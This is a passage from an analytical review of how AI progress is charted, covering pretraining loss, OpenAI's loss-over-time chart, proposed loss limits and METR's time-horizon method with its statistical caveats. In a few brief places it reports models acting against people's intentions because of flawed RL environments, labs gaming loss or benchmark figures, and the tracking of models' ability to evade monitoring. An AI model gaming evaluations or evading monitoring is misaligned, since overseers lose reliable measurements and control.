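| 2.8 | 50% | 27% | 50% | 42% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 55% | 45% | 53% |

Someone who plots only regular tasks will conclude that ability improves predictably as loss falls, while someone who plots only breakthrough tasks will conclude that loss can't be used to predict what a model is about to learn, even though both plots would be accurate. The average can also mislead, because its jump at the end comes entirely from one task.

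The 39% figure comes from one group's models and one list of tasks, so the share of all tasks that scale regularly could differ. The list was an ordinary one, though, and included well-known tests such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and parts of BIG-Bench. Lourie and colleagues also say that better measurement and fitting could remove some of the irregularity.

### Trends that flip with the validation text

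To calculate a loss, researchers must choose a text for the model to predict, called the validation text. When the models being compared were trained on different collections of text, no choice of validation text is neutral.

Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes program code. They tested the models on several tasks, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. The two families fell on the same curve when HellaSwag performance was plotted against loss on C4, but the C4 family appeared much better when the loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages.

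Only the horizontal position of the dots had changed, while the models' HellaSwag scores stayed the same. Suppose a C4 model and a RedPajama model both score 60%. Both might have a loss of 3.0 on web text, but on code the C4 model might have a loss of 2.5 and the RedPajama model 1.5, because the C4 model saw much less code in training. When the horizontal axis is loss on code, the C4 model reaches the same score at a much worse loss, and a reader could take this for a sign that C4 is the better training text.

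On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

The shape of a curve also depends on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues took ten tasks that a second research group had also used, and measured the loss of both groups' models on C4. Three of the tasks looked different in the two sets of results:

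- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results and followed a clean line in the other group's. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options.
- On BoolQ, the second group's scores had no trend. Its models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend appeared across the wider range in Gadre's results.
- On MMLU, both groups' scores rose, but the shape of the rise and the amount of scatter differed greatly.

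The BoolQ case suggests that some seemingly "trendless" tasks might show a trend if more varied models were tested. The lack of a trend across a handful of similar models is therefore not enough to conclude that scale has stopped helping.

### When equal loss does mean equal ability

The best reply to this criticism is that loss works well as an axis as long as the training text stays the same. Lourie and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data to the same loss had the same capabilities, even if they differed in size, settings, design or even tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

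Nicholas Lourie is the first author of both the 2025 critique and the 2026 paper, which relies on this result. The two papers are compatible because, if equal loss means equal ability, scores on a task form one curve for all models trained on that data, but the curve can still be flat, bent or falling. Somebody who has measured the curve can use it to compare two designs at the same loss, but can't necessarily extend it to losses no model has reached. The bent curve Du and colleagues found for MMLU is an example.

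Developers change their training text with nearly every model. Patel and Han did so deliberately in their experiment, so they compared their models by benchmark scores rather than loss. Loss is most trustworthy when all the models were trained on the same text, and a plot of loss for models from several companies, or for one company's models over several years, doesn't meet that condition.

### OpenAI's chart of loss over time

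In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart of loss by date for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The validation text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. Private code is less likely than public text to have leaked into training data, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

Pachocki regards training a language model as training a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the less space is needed to store the text using that model. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives the number of bits needed per token. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 comes to 1.43 bits, and the 0.76 that Pachocki links to groundbreaking mathematics comes to 1.10. A model with the lower loss would therefore compress OpenAI's code into about 23% less space than GPT-3.5 would.

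Critics questioned whether the sevenfold speed-up that Cotra and Denain found for METR reflects general progress, and whether it will last.

Ord objected to the validation text. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability improves. The same mechanism is behind the flipped trends on HellaSwag and CoQA. The best evidence against Ord is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a November 2026 study of 19 models whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov measured their losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text newer than the models. The three losses correlated strongly, and the study's main result barely depended on which one he used. This makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because losses on individual datasets did not always agree so well, and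 the validation text Ord objected to came from a single dataset, OpenAI's codebase.

The small amount of validation text is probably a lesser problem. All the models predicted the same text, so an unusually easy sample would lower every dot and leave the differences between the dots mostly unchanged.

Per-token losses aren't directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by multiplying each model's loss by its number of tokens, which gives a total for the whole text. For example, a model that splits a text into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 has a total of 900, and so does a model that splits the same text into 900 tokens and has a loss of 1.00. The two predict the text equally well, but the second looks worse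 on a chart of loss per token.

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one split the code into 5% fewer tokens and the chart doesn't correct for that, a model as good as GPT-4 would have moved from 0.91 to 0.96. That rise is larger than the drop in METR's fitted line over two years at the slow rate. The decline before 2026 would then look slower than it was, and the speed-up would look larger. The tokenizer change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

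### A burst of progress or a backlog

Even if every loss on the chart is accurate, the bend could have an ordinary cause. Commenting on METR's report in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, fixed the problem, and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR should have mentioned it.

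Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 0.90 to 0.80. A developer who kept compute constant for two years and then raised it tenfold would get such a sharp bend on a date axis, but on a compute axis the dots would lie on one smooth curve. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart but wished for a version with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from more compute and how much came from better methods.

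The explanations lead to different forecasts. METR's line falls by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the next nine months, an average of roughly 0.05 a year. If the 2026 fall came mostly from a backlog, this average may be a better guide than either slope. At that rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a little over a year instead of under five months. Pachocki is more optimistic about the pace. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), his post suggests that an avalanche of fundamental advances in this stage of training is conceivable as soon as 2027. Results from a few more models would help show which explanation is right, because a company can use up a backlog only once.

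### Loss as a speed limit

A limit on training compute would miss efficiency gains like the 44-fold one in Patel and Han's experiment. The common limits that Pachocki proposed would catch at least some of these gains, because they would include loss alongside other measurements. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, said that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

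In December, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan replied with three objections and a chart of his own company's losses, which also fall over time. Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, does not object to loss in general. He calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after the text-prediction stage.

His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 illustrates. The Chinese finance writer 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, adds the figures for two more models from his post. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic calculates internally:

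| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses are almost identical, but their scores rise from 130 to 140. Anthropic has a stake in this argument and the index is its own, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for the details of an index to explain. OpenAI's post is consistent with the objection. According to overfeed.news, it states that writing out reasoning before an answer doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

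Kaplan also objects that a laboratory could deliberately make its loss look worse. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he thinks changes to training could do this at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and since −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z in the validation text makes its loss infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

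The third objection is that laboratories under a limit would, Kaplan expects, put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. The same report mentions Anthropic's evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would slow if loss reached a limit. He fitted the Epoch AI index scores of his 19 models as a linear function of their loss and release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the pace of progress would remain, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%.

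The result comes from only 19 models, and the date term includes any improvement over time that didn't lower the loss, whether or not it came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov also doubts that the figure would hold for the leading closed models, especially if a limit left laboratories no other way to improve. OpenAI's history suggests that a limit would slow progress much less than the figure implies. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, so a limit just below GPT-4's would have allowed most of the progress in the three years between them.

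These objections count against using loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. Kaplan suggests also tracking the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

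## A full reading of one chart: METR's time horizons

METR measures an AI model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it. METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic vertical axis, and the points lie close to a rising straight line. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say the chart has encouraged calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

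A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, and those tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result. So the horizon doesn't mean that the model can stand in for an employee for a day and a half. It also doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for 12 hours, because METR ignores how long the model takes.

### From raw data to a dot

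METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The suite it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The shortest took a person about a second, and none took more than 30 hours. Software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at a task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful ones. If one engineer needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded.

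Next, each model attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model solves a task with a human time of t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

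horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, are close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. For a success rate of 80%, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.099. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.19 hours, or about 71 minutes, compared with 12 hours for a success rate of 50%.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
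| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

On this curve, the model still solves more than a third of the longest tasks in the suite. METR had no tasks long enough for such a model to fail almost every time, so the 50% point depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve.

Many of the tasks resemble each other, and METR sorts them into about 80 families. It weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so 16 similar tasks count together as much as 4 unrelated ones. To get an error range, METR repeatedly redraws families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve each time.

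Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. With base-2 logarithms, a line that rises by b per month has a doubling time of 1/b months. For example, a rise of 0.28 per month means a doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the dots onto a line.

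### How far one dot can move

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the uncertainty about this one dot equals 13 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the task suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses.

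In a March 2026 research note, METR tested how much its results depend on its choices of method. These choices had the largest effect on the result for Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was then the closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| With a pass on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| With the same β for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
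| With a correction for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Without the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| With the noise correction and without the public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model credit for tasks it failed takes three hours off its 50% horizon. This odd result arises because the fitted curve is sensitive to surprises. The fit penalises each result by the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, just as a language model's loss does for each token. If the curve gives a trivial task a 99.9% chance of success, the penalty is 0.001 for a pass and 6.9 for a failure. A model that occasionally fails trivial tasks therefore gets a shallow curve, and for a strong model a shallow curve crosses 50% further to the right. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

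METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that used the same β for all models best predicted results on held-out task families, which is a good reason to prefer it to the standard method.

METR's software had a related error until early March 2026. A term in the code kept β slightly too small, and fixing this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

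Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, so a developer could cheat by training a model on them. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of that drop to RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6's predecessor, Opus 4.5, had not mastered four of them. It succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts at those four, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

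Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can influence the estimate. These findings make cheating seem less likely, but the chart is still a concern because a handful of tasks can add almost five hours to a horizon.

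The human times are noisy too. By comparing attempts at the same task, METR estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging reduces the noise, and under METR's noise model the mean of four successful attempts falls within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length 80% of the time.

This noise also pushes the longest horizons upwards, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times came out too long by chance. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. METR warns against relying on that number, since doubling the existing noise in its simulations sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. A cruder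 check, capping every task at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

Every alternative in the table lies below the standard estimate, but METR's method also has an error that makes its horizons too short. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. Suppose two engineers finish a task in 2 and 3 hours, and a third gives up but would have needed 12. The geometric mean is 2.4 hours for the two successful times and 4.2 hours for all three. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

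### Few tasks, narrow topics and a small human sample

Critics had raised several of these problems. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that the suite has few long tasks, which cover a narrow range of topics. A developer that trains a model heavily on those topics could raise the model's horizon much faster than its general ability, perhaps without intending to.

To address the shortage of long tasks, METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the error ranges of the leading models much narrower. But Opus 4.6 came out a week later and was already so close to the limit of what the new suite could measure that its error range extended to 66 hours.

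METR largely agrees that its tasks cover a narrow range of topics. In its March note, it calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in both directions. The published ranges include only part of this uncertainty, although METR says they include it. METR calculates them by resampling task families from its own suite, so they can't represent kinds of work that the suite leaves out. Keeping 85% of the tasks private also gives only partial protection against training for the test, because a developer can train on a topic without seeing the test questions.

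Witkin (2026), another critic, objected to the small sample of people whose times set the scale. The best reply is the noise estimates in METR's note. METR concedes that the time for any one task may be badly wrong, but shows that the model horizons mostly stay within their published ranges after a correction. Those ranges are wide, however, so staying within them does little to support the central estimate. Witkin's objection therefore stands against a claim of "about 12 hours", but the small sample matters much less to the claim that horizons are growing quickly.

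### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results in November 2026, treating the human times as uncertain. This widened the horizons' error ranges by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

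Suppose three models, released a year apart, have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours. If the people who set the times were all unusually fast and every true time is 2.3 times longer, the horizons become 2.3, 9.2 and 36.8 hours. Both series double every six months, so on a logarithmic axis the correction raises the whole line without changing its slope.

An error changes the slope of the line only if it affects long and short tasks differently. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, and the public data can't rule this out. Strong engineers work faster, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short, and progress would be faster than the chart shows. If the 16-hour horizon in the example should be 32 hours while the 1-hour horizon is correct, the series has five doublings in two years instead of four, and the doubling time is 4.8 months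 instead of six.

A steady estimate of the doubling time also requires a long stretch of data. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. A line through those two points doubles every 2.0 months if we use 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and every 4.8 months if we leave out the public tasks for that model. Someone who wanted a dramatic headline could report only the first figure. The estimates differ less if we start from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and has a horizon of about 4 minutes. The doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is 4.7 months with the 12-hour estimate and 5.5 months with the lowest value in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes.

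### A stretch where longer tasks are hardly harder

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with results from 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and fitted the relationship between difficulty and human time to the data instead of assuming it was logarithmic.

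The relationship was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where models found a 25-minute task barely harder than a 3-minute one. A model could therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with a much smaller improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both steps cover the same distance on the chart.

For example, suppose difficulty is 10 for a 2-minute task, 11 for a 30-minute task and 14 for a 5-hour task, and the best model's ability starts at 10 and rises by 1 a year. The horizon grows 15-fold in the first year, then takes three years to grow another tenfold. A reader would see a burst followed by a slowdown, although ability rose steadily.

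Nguyen and Fithian's versions beat the same-β method on all 12 measures of how well they predicted results on held-back task families. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fall outside METR's 95% ranges. So the published ranges are too narrow in that part of the chart. They account for chance in which tasks METR chose, but not for the possibility that the relationship isn't straight.

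The two statisticians also found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. If they were, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases, but it actually does so in 83%. A model that has failed a task seven times will probably fail the eighth time too, so more attempts are a poor substitute for more tasks.

Most surprisingly, they found that the models' ability scores, before any conversion into human time, almost matched the horizons from the same-β version of METR's method once rescaled to fit METR's axis. The match was closer than for their own improved horizons. The straight line on METR's chart may therefore track the models' ability well but human time less well.

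### The unit on the vertical axis

Lewis, whose doubts about benchmark design came up earlier, also points out that METR's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on the suite. To see why, suppose a simplified suite has tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 second to 30 hours, and each model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it.

| Total score | Horizon |
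|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 minutes |
| 60% | 17 minutes |
| 70% | 56 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 9.4 hours |

Each 10-point increase in score multiplies the time horizon by 3.2. If models gain 10 points a year, then on linear axes the same passes and fails produce a straight line when plotted as scores and a curve that gets steeper every year when plotted as hours.

Hours are still a reasonable unit. A company that wants to hand over a day's work needs to know how long the tasks are, and it couldn't learn that from a score of "80% of METR's suite". But an exponential rise in hours doesn't show that anything inside the models is growing exponentially. Nor can we infer from a steady rise in points that the practical effects will be steady.

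A change in the rate of progress is harder to dismiss as an effect of the chosen unit. If the doubling time in the simplified suite halves, the points gained per year double, so both charts show the speed-up. The choice of unit affects how steep the line looks on an ordinary axis, but switching between total score and the logarithm of the horizon can't create a bend.

### Comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index

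Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, while METR uses a single suite, but the mathematics is nearly the same. Epoch AI's formula for a predicted score becomes METR's curve if we replace capability C with the natural logarithm of the horizon, difficulty D with the natural logarithm of the human time, and steepness a with β.

The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from how well models do, while METR bases it on how long people take. Nguyen and Fithian describe the trade-off. Epoch AI can include any benchmark, even if nobody has timed humans on it, but a score of 155 has no meaning outside the index. METR's hours are easy to interpret but require expensive human testing for every task.

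Index points should therefore be compared with the logarithm of the horizon. If the two scales measure the same ability, steady growth of the index corresponds to a constant doubling time on METR's chart. But converting index points into hours magnifies errors. If the horizon grows tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, each point adds about 17% to the horizon. The published range for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is 4.2 points wide, would then span a factor of 1.9 in hours, before including any error in the conversion itself.

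*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) relies on such a conversion. Naam, a technology writer, calculates from index scores that the leading models of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own internal work. When Naam uses the same models for both figures, the ratio falls to 33.

Some of that gap probably comes from the conversion. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 in February was about 70 minutes. To reach 26.7 hours by September, it would have had to double about every six weeks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 4.4 hours, and the ratio to OpenAI's figure would be about 22. A sudden jump in the spring, like the one dprkay saw at Anthropic's Mythos, could justify a horizon above 4.4 hours. Even a ratio of 22 is large, and it fits other evidence that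 models do worse on messy real work than on tasks a program can grade. But the ratio of 133 doesn't measure how wrong METR's chart is, because METR never measured the 26.7 hours.

### The chart after the November 2026 update

According to Nguyen and Fithian, the old version of the chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR published the next version on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement and on which models remain weaker.

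Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the latest values, citing the news site The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For earlier periods, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives these doubling times:

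| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10-fold |

(Newsroom America writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that was the pace of only the newer models on it.)

The short periods in the middle of the table contain few leading models, so the difference between 185 and 135 days could easily be noise. The fall from 210 days to 110 is much larger than the 10% by which ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time. If the fall is an artefact, it would have to come from an error that favours recent models, such as a change in the mix of tasks. If the new pace holds, someone who still used the seven-month trend would predict 3.3-fold growth a year and be too low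 by a factor of three after one year.

A working week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in the old suite, so the new estimate depends on the added tasks. If their times are expert estimates as noisy as the earlier ones, one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of 4, and a "40-hour" task might easily take 15 hours or 100. Errors that differ from task to task partly cancel when METR fits a curve to many tasks. But if the experts tend to overestimate long projects, or tend to underestimate them, those errors would not cancel. They would change the slope of the trend line because they affect only the newest models.

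Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising evenly with human time beyond 30 hours. If 40-hour and 400-hour tasks are about equally hard for models, as 3-minute and 25-minute tasks were, the horizon could rise sharply after a modest improvement. If longer tasks are unusually hard, the horizon could stop rising while models keep getting better. METR's standard curve would not show either case, so future versions of the chart need an accompanying plot of difficulty against human time.

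### Which conclusions survive the checks

None of these corrections comes close to removing the growth in the length of tasks that models complete. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose 180-fold by METR's standard estimates. With the table's lowest value for Opus 4.6, the rise is still 80-fold. If GPT-4's horizon was also 2.3 times METR's estimate, the rise would be 35-fold.

The chart also supports a doubling time of several months and the finding that recent models have improved faster than the long-run trend, although the size of the speed-up depends on the tasks. It doesn't show whether the line is straight or bends upwards, because curves of several shapes fit within ranges this wide.

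The data support claims about single models much less well. If two leading models released in the same season have horizons of 10 and 12 hours, the data can't show which ranks higher, because leaving out a few tasks could reverse the order. They also can't show that a model "can do 12 hours of work". It is fair to say that Opus 4.6 completes about half of METR's software tasks that take a person 12 hours, and about 80% of those that take a little over an hour. The 12-hour figure could be several times too high or too low.

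## Choosing a curve: exponential, power law or sigmoid

METR's 2025 paper reported an R² of 0.98 for the straight line on its time-horizon chart, meaning that an exponential trend accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. METR also found that an exponential fits much better than linear growth in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This rules out those two alternatives, but many other curves fit the same points about as closely and diverge from the exponential after the last one.

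### Curves that separate late

Take an exponential x and a ceiling K. The formula h = x / (1 + x/K) gives a sigmoid that starts out like the exponential and levels off at K. When the sigmoid has reached 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% higher. In this made-up example, x starts at one minute and quadruples every year:

| Year | Exponential | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 10,000 minutes | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes |
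|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 4 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 942 |

To know whether the ceiling is 167 hours or 17, a forecaster in year 4 has to distinguish a horizon of 250 minutes from one of 204 minutes, which is 18% lower. The software fix described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and a correction of that size could move a fitted ceiling tenfold. METR gives this sensitivity as one reason for not fitting a sigmoid. When all the points are on the left side of the curve, small changes in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

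A power law with a floor is just as easy to mistake for one without a floor. Suppose the loss is 1.7 + 2.3 × C^(−0.15), where C is compute and 1.7 is the floor. At C = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the losses are 4.00, 3.33, 2.85, 2.52 and 2.28. When both axes are logarithmic, a straight line fits these points with an R² of 0.99. Extending the line to C = 10⁸ gives a loss of 1.26, which is below the floor, while the true value is 1.85.

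Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), which is about how often events of different sizes occur, warns that a high R² is no evidence for a power law, because data that follow other curves can also produce one. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* says that straight-line fits on log-log plots can be "grossly erroneous".

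*Skaling* (2026) compares a new scaling law for language models with the Chinchilla law, which has separate terms for model size and amount of text. On one set of training runs, the new law had an R² of 0.998 and the Chinchilla law 0.995. When the two were extended to larger models, the Chinchilla law's error was about three times as large (1.48 against 0.47), but on the most distant points the errors were nearly equal (2.46 against 2.32). A reader could not have predicted either result from the R² values.

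Extra parameters make a fit look better. Suppose four models, released a year apart, have time horizons of 1, 2.5, 3.5 and 8.6 hours. An exponential comes close to all four points and forecasts 16 hours for the fifth year. A cubic curve through the logarithms has two more parameters, so it passes exactly through every point, and it forecasts 116 hours.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's chart

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as frontier models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). This fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, whereas METR's own sigmoid fit had put it far in the future.

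A sigmoid of this kind reaches exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the inflection date, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling must be below about 4.6 hours.

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error. The square root of that number gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fit minimised |
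|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes | Squared error in minutes |
| Product of sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes | Error in predicted passes and fails |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Squared error in log horizon |
| Product of splines (flexible pieced-together curves) | 512 | 23 minutes | Error in predicted passes and fails |
| Product of exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Error in predicted passes and fails |

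The sigmoid seems to win by a wide margin. But it is the only curve in the table that the researchers fitted by the same measure they used for the ranking, and that measure gives nearly all the weight to the longest horizons. Compare two misses:

| Predicted | Measured | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 160 minutes | 1,600 | 0.17 |
| 1 minute | 4 minutes | 9 | 4 |

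The first miss is 178 times as bad as the second when measured in minutes, but the second is 23 times as bad as the first when measured in doublings (base-2 logarithms). METR fitted logarithms, so its line has to fit early and late models about equally well. If a curve is scored in minutes, its fit to the early models hardly matters. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of four minutes would raise the curve's mean squared error over the 15 models by only about 1.

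The last row of the table is the best evidence that the ranking mostly compares fitting methods. The product of exponentials has a term for reasoning, and as that term shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches METR's exponential. This more flexible curve scored 2,875, but it could have scored about 340 or better if the researchers had fitted it to get the best score.

I think logarithms are the better choice here, because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly a percentage of the horizon.

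Twenty percent of GPT-5's horizon is 27 minutes, so a curve that typically comes within 5 minutes of the dots is probably following some of their noise. Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair and point out that they scored every curve on the same data they fitted it to.

### Several technologies in a row

The product of sigmoids is the more interesting proposal. It treats a model's horizon as

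horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" and "reasoning" are two separate sigmoids over time, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason before they answer. Steady exponential growth can come from several technologies that each level off. Suppose each one multiplies the horizon by 10 over two years, and a new one starts just as the last levels off. The horizon goes from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If no fourth technology arrives, growth stops at 1,000, and we could not have predicted this from the earlier data.

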